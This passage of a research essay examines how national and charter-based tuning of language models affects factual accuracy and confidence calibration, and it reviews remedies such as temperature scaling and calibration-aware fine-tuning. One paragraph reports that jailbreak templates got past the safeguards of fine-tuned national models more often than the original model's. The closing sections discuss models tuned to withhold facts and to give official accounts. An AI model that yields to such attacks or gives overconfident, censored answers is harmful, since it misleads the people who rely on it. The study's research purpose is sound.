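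General benchmarks are also poor at detecting damage confined to a few subjects. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of them on forbidden subjects. The model is perfectly calibrated on the other 990, but on those ten it is 95% confident and right only three times. If the ten answers fall in their own confidence bin, they add 0.01 × 0.65, or 0.0065, to the expected calibration error. The seven wrong answers lower accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Both changes are smaller than the usual difference between two training runs, so a model can score normally on a general benchmark while getting most questions on forbidden subjects wrong.

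## What national models and written charters show

China's content rules keep some true statements out of a model's answers. Developers of national models elsewhere usually want to add local facts that foreign models never learned instead. Some developers also train models on written charters that call for honesty about uncertainty. If tuning a model toward a country can make it more reliable, the evidence should come from these national models and from models trained on charters.

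### The case for local text

Text in most languages is scarce, and even a model built around Korean is trained mostly on English. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 13.0 trillion are general English text and 1.1 trillion (under 6%) are general Korean text.

*Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) tested models on real questions from a Korean search system. When answering from memory, Llama 2 and Gemma, which were trained on little Korean text, made up many of their answers, and so did Polyglot.

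The kind of training text seems to matter too. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes a model that did well on KMMLU, a test of 35,030 questions from Korean exams. Its developers largely credit the Korean academic papers, research reports and patents in its training data, though this is their interpretation, not an experimental result. The telecoms company KT also reports top results on KMMLU in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). KT built its model to reflect the values and common sense of Korean society, but it also used cleaner data and a new tokenizer, so we can't tell from the score how much the values contributed.

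*From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B, on several datasets. Questions and answers built from South Korea's national curriculum produced the largest gains on tests of Korean cultural knowledge and on a test of agreement with Korean values. A dataset of TikTok and Reddit posts about culture barely improved scores on either. In this case, teaching a country's values didn't conflict with teaching facts about it.

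More local knowledge could also improve calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions about Korea and gets 40 right. Its ECE is 0.50. If local training helps it get 65 right and its confidence stays the same, ECE falls to 0.25. But if the training mostly teaches it to write better Korean, the model might become more confident without getting more answers right.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

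SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, built with Singaporean government funding. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) describes two versions made from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. The team trained the smaller model on another 150 billion tokens and the larger one on another 33.5 billion, using a mix of Southeast Asian instructions, translations, code and reasoning problems. Both models then learned from example answers and from a much larger Nvidia model, which scored the answers they generated token by token. Finally, the team merged each one with an existing Nvidia model.

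The next table gives knowledge scores on a scale where random guessing earns zero. The "before" columns are for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and Super.

| Language | 30B before | 30B after | 120B before | 120B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| Filipino | 61.2 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 79.2 |
| Indonesian | 71.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 82.6 |
| Malay | 61.6 | 53.3 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Thai | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
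| Vietnamese | 63.3 | 55.5 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Average | 52.5 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 69.0 |

The larger model improved in every language, but the smaller one lost 4 to 8 points in three of them. On a separate test of cultural understanding, the larger model's average across seven languages rose from 35 to 56, and the smaller model's from 34 to 39.

These changes don't match the amount of local text. Malay had one of the highest weights in the added text, yet the smaller model's Malay score fell by 8 points. Filipino had no text of its own at that stage and appeared only in the later example answers, yet the larger model's Filipino score rose by 29 points. Before the training, the larger model had scored 11 points below the smaller one in Filipino, though a larger model should know at least as much. Its low score may reflect the way it answered, in which case part of the gain came from fixing that.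 Most of the knowledge questions are also translated general ones, so they barely test knowledge of local facts. Individual scores may also contain errors, because the report's Indonesian results for conversation and for text generation are identical for all five models.

The report describes no separate stage for tuning SEA-LION's values. They come from Nvidia's models and the training text, so value tuning can't explain the smaller model's losses.

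*SEA-LION-v4.8* includes no calibration figures. But the team ran every question eight times per model, so it could use those answers to check how often a model repeats a wrong answer and how often its answer changes.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Swiss universities and a Swiss supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch, so there is no earlier model to compare it with. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the text isn't English.

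The team wrote SwitzerlandQA, a test with questions about Switzerland in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. Comparing a model's results with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, gives a rough idea of whether it knows more about Switzerland than you would expect from its general ability. All the models in the table are assistants.

| Model | MMLU | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 63.1 |
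| OLMo 2 7B | 60.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 60.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 74.3 |

Apertus 8B and OLMo 2 7B, an American model that focuses on English, have nearly the same MMLU score, but Apertus leads by 16 points on Swiss questions. It also beats Llama 3.1 8B on them despite scoring 11.5 points lower on MMLU. This is some of the best evidence that training text from outside the English-speaking world adds local knowledge. Part of the lead may come from better reading comprehension, since the questions are in five languages and only one is English.

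General ability can outweigh this advantage. Llama 3.3 70B answers more Swiss questions correctly than Apertus 70B. Apertus also had less Swiss material than you might expect of a national model. Its developers didn't use some possible Swiss sources, listed in an appendix, in the main training.

The base models scored 62.1 (8B) and 60.2 (70B) on SwitzerlandQA, so the 70B model gained 7 points in post-training and the 8B model gained 1. On MMLU, the 70B model's score rose from 65.2 to 69.6 and the 8B model's fell from 61.6 to 60.9. But the team scored the base models on their answer probabilities and the assistants on their written answers, so these differences combine the effects of training and test format. None of the benchmarks Hernández-Cano and colleagues list for the assistants measures calibration.

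Version 1.5 of Apertus came out in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site lists reasoning and better instruction following among the additions. The journalist Sara Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times but was still less competitive because of weaknesses on key tasks.

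### National models in six languages

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight national models and two American ones on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Two of the models, Thailand's Typhoon and Sweden's Nordic-Llama3, were built from Llama 3 8B, so both can be compared with the original.

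| Language of the questions | Llama 3 8B | Typhoon | Nordic-Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 47.1% | 45.8% | 22.5% |
| Norwegian | 62.4% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| English | 97.0% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| French | 81.9% | 85.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 45.9% | 46.8% | 30.3% |
| Korean | 37.9% | 35.9% | 22.8% |

Neither Typhoon nor Nordic-Llama3 gained on its own region's questions, where the differences were only about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian. Nordic-Llama3 lost 9 to 25 points in the other five languages, and in Thai and Korean it did no better than random guessing among four options. It may have lost ability in these languages, or it may have stopped answering in the expected format. Typhoon had no comparable losses, so adapting a model to one country doesn't have to lower its scores in other languages.

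The Korean results are better for national models. Exaone, from the Korean company LG, scored 44.8% on the Korean questions, 7 points above the similarly sized Llama 3 8B. HyperClovaX, from Naver, scored 71.7%, higher than every other non-American model but below GPT-4o's 87.6%.

Fifteen native speakers also rated written answers from 1 to 5. Typhoon's Thai answers scored higher than Llama 3 8B's for fluency (3.0 against 1.0) but lower for relevance and cultural fit (3.0 against 3.5 on both). With so few raters per country, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

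The clearest loss was in safety. Chae and colleagues put ten harmful requests into 75 templates designed to get around a model's safeguards. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama 3 8B and two to three times as often against the two models built from it. Further training apparently weakened the original model's refusals. It could also weaken a learned tendency to express uncertainty, but the study didn't measure calibration.

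A national model can also be built abroad. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built. Buyers of such a model would need to test it for gaps left by the original developer and for any effects of local tuning.

### How cultural content shrinks during post-training

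Typhoon's results raise the question of whether post-training is the right stage for teaching a model about a country. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cohere Labs, examined how much cultural material each training stage contains. The researchers had a language model label 5.6 million pieces of training data, counting text as cultural if it involved topics such as customs, food, holidays or social values.

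| Stage | Dataset | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The later datasets contain far more maths and code, which explains much of the drop. The exact shares are less certain, because the researchers labelled whole documents for pre-training but only the user's prompt for the other stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a local custom. They also sampled the smaller languages in CulturaX heavily. Agreement with human labels was modest, and especially low for English. The shares describe only the data, so they can't show that a model loses cultural knowledge as training goes on.

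Two experiments tested whether more emphasis on culture would help. In the first, the team further fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an assistant with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the cultural part of a general dataset. In the second, they trained the base version on the whole dataset, with the examples labeled by culture, place and subject, and compared it with a copy trained on the same data without labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

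| Test | Cultural examples only | All examples, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural facts | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| School maths in several languages | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge in several languages | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Questions that test for stereotypes | 0.0 | +6.0 |

Training on cultural examples alone lowered the maths score by 5 points. A control trained on an equally large random sample would show whether the cause was the cultural content or more training on a narrower set. The second experiment suggests the narrower set was the cause, because that model was trained on all the same cultural examples and its maths score did not fall. Neither method improved recall of everyday cultural facts. Post-training can apparently change how a model uses what it knows about a culture, but there is no sign in these experiments that it adds missing facts.

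### How a written principle becomes a training signal

In Constitutional AI, a method introduced in 2022, a model rewrites and ranks answers using a list of principles. Training uses the probability that the ranking model, or judge, gives each answer, so a pair it finds evenly matched stays near 50–50. When Anthropic's researchers had the judge reason before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60% because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme answers. A judge applying a written text can therefore be far more certain than the text justifies, and developers can correct for this.

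Apertus is a national model whose developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages. They asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Of the non-neutral responses, 97.3% were in favour. The article on knowledge and reasoning, which covers uncertainty, had 99.4% approval, and respondents ranked it the most important.

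By contrast, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that raters comparing answers in English data chose hedged ones less often than plain ones. People may want a model to express doubt in principle but still prefer the confident one when choosing between answers. If so, training on a charter could encourage a model to express doubt that training on raters' choices would discourage. The two groups differed in nationality and task, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

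Training used the charter to rate answers to controversial prompts. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, first sorted the prompts into 72,698 controversial ones and 380,537 others. Its labels matched human labels 73% of the time. Five models and an early version of Apertus then wrote answers. Qwen3-32B received the whole charter with each answer to a controversial prompt and rated the answer from 1 to 9, without giving reasons. It also compared the five best answers in pairs. Training then made the higher-ranked answers more likely.

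The other prompts were mostly technical, factual or mathematical questions with one correct answer. For these, the team used an existing reward model that didn't apply the charter, so the charter's rules on admitting uncertainty had the least direct influence on the questions where calibration matters most. The rules could still have some effect, because the training data included 226 examples about the charter and some answers from a model told to follow it. The recommended system prompt also repeats the rule about not guessing. But the five recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all preferred wrong answers without a hedge. If the one used for Apertus shares this bias, training on these questions may have worked against the charter.

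The choice of judge matters too. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is one of the models that Casademunt and colleagues found withholding facts about Chinese politics, though it may still judge other models' answers fairly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked it by making good answers worse step by step and seeing whether its scores fell. That shows it can recognise a poor answer, but not that it can recognise unjustified confidence, which is harder.

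### How strongly the Swiss method pushes

Apertus learned from ranks instead of raw scores, using a method called QRPO. An answer's reward is the share of ten reference answers that score no higher than it does. Moving up one place therefore adds 0.1 to the reward, regardless of the gap between the judge's scores.

The formula for RLHF gives the end point here as well, with one change. The developers divided β, which they set at 5, by the number of tokens in the answer. If two answers of n tokens are one place apart, training multiplies the odds of the better one by

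exp(0.1 × n / 5).

For an average answer of about 170 tokens, this is roughly 30. For a one-word answer it is 1.02, or almost no change, and even moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives only 1.22. The method therefore strongly affects the choice between long answers but has very little direct effect on short ones, such as a date or a name. It could still make short answers overconfident if the effect carries over from long ones, as Xiao, Hou and colleagues suggested for other preference training. The developers also used very small training steps, so training may have stopped well before this end point.

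### What the texts require

Charters and government rules differ in whether they cover honesty about uncertainty at all.

| Text | What it requires about uncertainty | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Charter (August 2025) | Acknowledge uncertainty and "say that the answer is unknown rather than guess" | Models from the Swiss AI Initiative |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026 version) | Match confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies | Anthropic's Claude models |
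| OpenAI's Model Spec (first version, 2024) | Prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one | OpenAI's models |
| US order on "woke AI" (July 2025) | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Models that federal agencies buy |

China's national standard treats an answer as accurate if it fits scientific knowledge and mainstream opinion, whereas Anthropic's text explicitly allows a model to disagree with official bodies. On a disputed historical event, a developer following the Chinese standard would train a model to agree with the accepted account, while one following Anthropic's text would train it to match its confidence to the evidence.

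The American order combines both kinds of rule. It requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, but it also restricts content by barring developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to keep out. It doesn't set a calibration standard that models must meet.

Training a model to avoid banned content is easier than training it to express uncertainty honestly, because a judge can usually tell from an answer whether it contains a forbidden claim. A judge can't tell from the answer "I think Bern became the seat of the Swiss government in 1848" whether the model's confidence was low. If the judge rewards every hedge, the model will learn to hedge even when its confidence is high. To teach calibration, the reward has to depend on whether the answer is right or on some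 measure of the model's own confidence.

Even a clear ranking of outcomes leaves much undecided. The first Model Spec ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a developer assigns these outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect the following scores.

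| Response | Expected points | If p = 30% | If p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 4p | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Hedged answer | 1 + 2p | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| No answer | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model scores best by declining to answer when its chance of being right is below 50%, and by sounding certain when it is above 50%. Hedging is never the best choice, even though the text ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points, hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and 83%. So two developers could follow the same text faithfully and produce models that express doubt very differently.

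### Whether charters change measured calibration

The Apertus report doesn't compare the calibration of models trained with and without the charter. The 2022 Constitutional AI paper mainly tested how helpful and harmless people found the assistants.

Results for finished models can't isolate a charter's effect on calibration. Claude Opus 4.6, whose developer's constitution calls for calibrated confidence, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on *ConfidenceBench*, but the two companies used different guidelines, data and methods. Apertus would allow a more direct test. Its developers have released their training code, data and intermediate versions, so an outside group could repeat the last training stage without the charter and compare the new model's ECE with the original's.

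### Training for truth can move political answers

The American order assumes that a developer can make a model both truthful and politically neutral. Fulay and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using datasets about science, common misconceptions and other factual topics. They then used these models to score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

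The reward models tended to give the left-leaning statements higher scores, especially the larger models. This tendency was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Facts may explain some of this pattern. Political statements about climate often contain or imply claims that evidence can test, so a model that has learned to prefer true statements might favour one side. Statements about the death penalty depend more on moral judgement. But facts are a weaker explanation for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about whose interests should come first. The model could also have learned to associate the style of true statements in the training data with the style of one political side.

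In later experiments, Kamal et al. and Graham et al. found that training on neutral or balanced data can also shift a model's political answers, so a shift after training on facts isn't necessarily caused by truthfulness.

A developer trying to meet both of the order's requirements might train the model back toward the political centre. This correction should leave factual answers unchanged if the shift came from style, but if the shift came partly from facts, it could make the model less accurate or less certain about well-supported claims, such as the causes of recent warming. Testing the model on factual questions about the same political topics before and after the correction would show which had happened.

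## How calibration can be kept or restored after value tuning

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training, change the training itself or steer the model without retraining it. Researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies only on general-purpose models, so any claim about how well they would work after value tuning is an inference. The exception is DISCA, a method for steering a model toward the values of a particular country, but its main experiments didn't measure factual accuracy or calibration.

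### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy corrects the probabilities and leaves the model alone. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

p′(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options, it divides the log-odds by T. In the earlier example, preference training with β = 0.1 turned a probability of 60% into 98.9%, or odds of about 86 to 1. With T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of 86, about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, 90% is still far too high, and restoring 60% requires T = 11.

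Developers choose T using questions with known answers that they didn't use in training. They pick the value that gives the lowest average of −log p′(right answer), a score that penalizes confident errors heavily. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that T has a single best value as long as the model gets at least one of the questions wrong. If the model gets them all right, the fit pushes its confidence toward 100%, so a small set of easy questions can make overconfidence worse.

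Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, so it doesn't change accuracy. For the same reason, it can't undo a change of answer. If tuning on raters' preferences moved a model from 60% confidence in answer A to 97.5% in answer B, a higher temperature lowers its confidence in B but still leaves B ranked first. On questions with two options, temperature scaling also can't change which questions the model answers with more confidence. If the model was more confident in a wrong answer to one question than in a right answer to another, it still will be after scaling.

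A single temperature works best if training sharpened the model's answers to every question equally, which is unlikely. Suppose the model gave its answer to another question a 90% probability, and training left that unchanged because the raters were evenly split. The T of 11 that corrects the model's confidence on the first question would lower this 90% to 55%.

Languages may need different temperatures too. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that developers had fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, using matching questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. Fitting a temperature for each language on 500 questions lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.029, while using the English temperature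 left the models 2.1 points underconfident.

*XDecideBench* (2026) had better results with a temperature fitted on English data. On requests to a voice assistant in twelve languages, this temperature cut the ECE of Qwen3.8 27B from 0.13–0.20 to 0.03–0.09. That model started with much larger errors, so even a rough correction could reduce them a lot. A team that has tuned a model for one country could start with the English temperature, but would need local questions to check the result.

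Even a well-fitted temperature can't make up for confidence scores that are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer in English, the models that Du and colleagues tested were more confident in the right one 89% of the time, compared with 85% in Tamil. To reach 95% accuracy, an application had to set its confidence threshold so high in Tamil that it accepted only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

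Labelled local questions can be scarce, so some researchers calibrate the tuned model against the base model instead, as in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025). In one method, described in *BaseCal* (2026), researchers choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This makes sense when the two models give the same answer, but if value tuning has changed the answer, the base model's confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to whether the new one is correct.

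For questions about opinion, developers have to fit the temperature to the spread of people's answers. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a temperature fitted to single correct labels left models' probabilities mismatched with the spread of human judgements in all nine of its setups. The models were small and the human judgements came from English speakers. Still, fitting a temperature on exam questions does not ensure that a model's probabilities match the share of Jordanians who hold a view.

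### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the overconfidence they had traced to preference training. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) adds a short round of training to the finished assistant:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions with known answers. The team used 3,000 on general knowledge, medicine and school science.
2. Ask the model to answer each with a single letter.
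3. Train it with LoRA to give the right letter, using the loss −log π(right letter). The team made five passes over the questions.

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but on questions with a correct answer. The loss is about 4.6 when the model assigns the correct letter a probability of 1% and about 0.9 when it assigns 40%, so a model that is often wrong can lower its loss by spreading probability across the options. Adding an explicit penalty for poor calibration made little difference at this stage.

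A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy much more but left the model overconfident, so the team added a calibration penalty. Before each pass, a program sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates the share it gets right in each bin. That share becomes the target probability for the model's top option, so if the model gets 70% of a bin right, the target for that bin is 70%. The rest of the probability is divided among the other options, keeping their existing order. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and these targets.

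The table shows results on new questions from the same three sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, second version | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
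| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

CFT lowered ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and slightly raised accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. When ECE was recalculated with 14 bins instead of 10, CFT had the lower error in five of eight comparisons. On a version of ECE that checks the probability of every answer letter, not only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better for all four models in the tests the table reports.

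The second version's large accuracy gains did not extend to another science test, where it did about as well as plain CFT. The calibration penalty also helped little. In three of the four models, adding it changed ECE by no more than 0.002 and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Nearly doubling the penalty's weight cut accuracy to 39–49%, and training on the penalty alone produced random guessing.

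Xiao and colleagues explain this trade-off with a theory of two accuracy ranges. The boundary between them is the highest accuracy that a given model design can reach with an ECE of zero, say 60%. Below 60%, in the calibratable range, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above 60%, in the non-calibratable range, some calibration error always remains, and reducing it lowers accuracy. They place ordinary assistants in the calibratable range and their second version in the non-calibratable range.

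Nobody knows where the boundary lies for a real model. The second range is better understood as a limit on what one round of training can achieve, and developers can still apply temperature scaling afterwards. It can't be a limit on calibration itself, because using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer brings ECE to zero, however accurate the model is.

CFT suits a value-tuned model that has become overconfident. In these tests, judge models liked the assistants' answers about as much after CFT as before, but they were rating general helpfulness. Training on exam questions might weaken the values a model has just learned, and nobody has checked whether it does. CFT's effect on calibration has also been tested only on multiple-choice questions, so it may not extend to written answers.

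### Bounded-margin DPO

CFT repairs a model after preference training has made it overconfident, while Huang and colleagues tried to prevent some of the damage. Their version of DPO adds the stopping point that the ordinary one lacks. With Δ again as the gap that training has opened between the chosen and rejected answers, the ordinary loss is −log σ(βΔ), and the bounded version is

−log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V).

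H is the starting model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling M, the loss stops changing, so training no longer pushes the two answers apart. M falls from 3.8 when the starting model is certain, which corresponds to a 98% preference for the chosen answer, to about 1.4, or 80%, when it is as uncertain as possible.

The team compared the two losses on Mistral-7B over ten passes through the same preference data.

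| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | ECE, ordinary DPO | ECE, bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 0.354 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The largest reduction in confident errors was 35.3%, after eight passes. After a single pass, the reduction ranged from 2.4% to 10.8% across four starting models, which is a better guide for developers who train briefly. The bounded version also kept its accuracy on the factual questions and scored 62.7% on MMLU, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO.

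Bounded DPO slows the loss of calibration but doesn't stop it. ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. It also can't repair existing overconfidence. This Mistral model had already been post-trained and made 1,615 confident errors before the experiment began. In Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO had not caused runaway growth, the ceiling made almost no difference.

A team with preference pairs from local raters could switch to this loss without collecting new data, though none has reported doing so. The ceiling on the implied preference depends on the model's uncertainty, not on how much the raters agree. If raters prefer one answer by 60 to 40 and the data record only the winner, training can still push the implied preference as high as 98%. Collecting several votes per pair and training on the split would give each pair a stopping point that reflects how the raters voted.

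### Keeping facts during fine-tuning

Lowering a model's confidence doesn't restore facts it has forgotten, so those need a different remedy. Becker and colleagues changed the training data with a method called Recall Rewrite. It splits each training answer into claims and uses their probing test to find the ones the base model doesn't know. A stronger model then removes those claims and keeps the style and the rest of the content. If too little remains to answer the question, the training answer becomes a refusal. In their conversations, 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the probing test.

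They trained Qwen3 4B on the original answers and on the rewritten ones.

| | Original answers | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Biography claims that were true | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of true biography claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies declined (of 500) | 4 | 252 |
| Claims on wider topics that were true | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Number of true claims on wider topics | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Wider topics declined (of 500) | 2 | 55 |

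The model's biography score on the paper's main measure rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but a refusal gets a perfect score on that measure. The model made fewer false claims largely by saying less, and its biographies contained only half as many true claims. It declined more questions about things that don't exist, which is useful, but also more that it could have answered. Its average score on maths, coding and similar tests fell by only 0.9 points.

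Cultural data, such as a native speaker's description of a festival, is valuable because it contains details the model hasn't learned, and Recall Rewrite would delete them. The method suits projects that are meant to change a model's manners or values and have another way to supply local facts, such as further pre-training or a search tool.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* offers a way to teach a model new facts while protecting old ones. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 points. The researchers then used self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in training and penalizes the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. With this method, accuracy fell by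 only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

The researchers also tried updating only the attention layers, which move information between words. This kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. This method might suit survey tuning, where the targets are opinions and there are few facts to learn. LoRA, the usual choice for survey tuning, didn't protect old facts nearly as well as self-distillation in these tests. When the training data contained only facts the model already knew, it forgot almost nothing, which fits the small losses that Nie and colleagues found after changing a model's values.

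Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting in training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak after standard SFT, 1.7 after self-distillation and 0.9 after attention-only training. Attention-only training made the model a little less helpful than standard SFT did. Neither remedy has been tested in tuning toward a culture's values, and the experiments didn't measure calibration. Self-distillation preserves the probabilities of a saved copy of the model, so if that copy is overconfident, the tuned model is likely to be too.

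### Steering without retraining

The simplest way to steer a model toward a country's values is to describe them in the prompt. This can't make the model forget facts, because its weights don't change, but it may have little effect. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose which of two groups to spare. They compared each model's preferences on six attributes, such as age and number of lives, with those of real people in 20 countries. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, describing the country's values reduced the distance from human preferences only slightly, from 0.454 to 0.452.

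Their own method, DISCA, works on the model's scores for the two options:

1. It builds four personas for the country from World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus a national average.
2. The model scores both options once as each persona and once with no persona. It does this with the options in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first.
3. DISCA moves the model's log-odds toward the average of the personas.
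4. It searches for a small further adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of it when two separate searches disagree.
5. After the first 50 dilemmas, it increasingly pulls each decision toward the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

For Phi-4, the distance fell to 0.346. It fell by 10% to 24% in six of the seven models and by 3% in the smallest. Most of the gain came from the personas and the running average. Dropping the fourth step slightly improved the results. A single prompt asking Phi-4 to answer as six different personas reached 0.364, so a user without access to the scores could get most of the benefit. On two other tests of cultural values, naming the country in the prompt or averaging the personas worked better than DISCA.

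DISCA's results depend less on using the right country's personas than its design suggests. Using the wrong country's personas raised the distance by at most 0.003 in a 7-billion-parameter model and by about 0.02 in a 14-billion-parameter one, while the full method had lowered it by about 0.09 and 0.07. The distance also tends to fall when decisions are less extreme, and a well-chosen temperature alone produces part of the reduction. Some of the apparent cultural alignment may therefore come from correcting overconfidence.

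Steering avoids forgetting but can still change factual answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth tended to lower accuracy. A prompt asking for deference to elders might do the same. Developers could limit this risk by steering the model only on questions of value. That requires a reliable way to tell value questions from factual ones, and the model that sorted prompts for Apertus often disagreed with human labels.

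### Changed wording and withheld facts

If value tuning has changed how a model hedges, better probabilities won't help readers who see only the text. Asking the model to admit doubt is a poor fix. In Huang and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, it removed only 5.6% of confident errors and also eliminated many right answers. The best of the five fixes they tried that need no retraining removed 8.3%. Moving an answer into the user's message, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, improves a confidence score but doesn't change the answer's wording.

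A more promising approach is to calibrate the probability first and then choose wording that matches it. A Japanese service would use the calibrated probability to decide which answers end in "to omoimasu" ("I think") and which ask the reader to check. Training examples that are firm about facts and warm about personal troubles, like those of Shi and colleagues, reduce the conflict between firmness and warmth.

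Calibration is hardest to restore when a model has been tuned to withhold facts. Suppose a model must choose between a true account and an official one, and is right on 30% of questions. With two options, temperature scaling can't lower its confidence in the account it chooses below 50%, so it remains at least 20 percentage points overconfident. Temperature scaling also doesn't change which account the model ranks first, so it still chooses the official one on the other 70% of questions.

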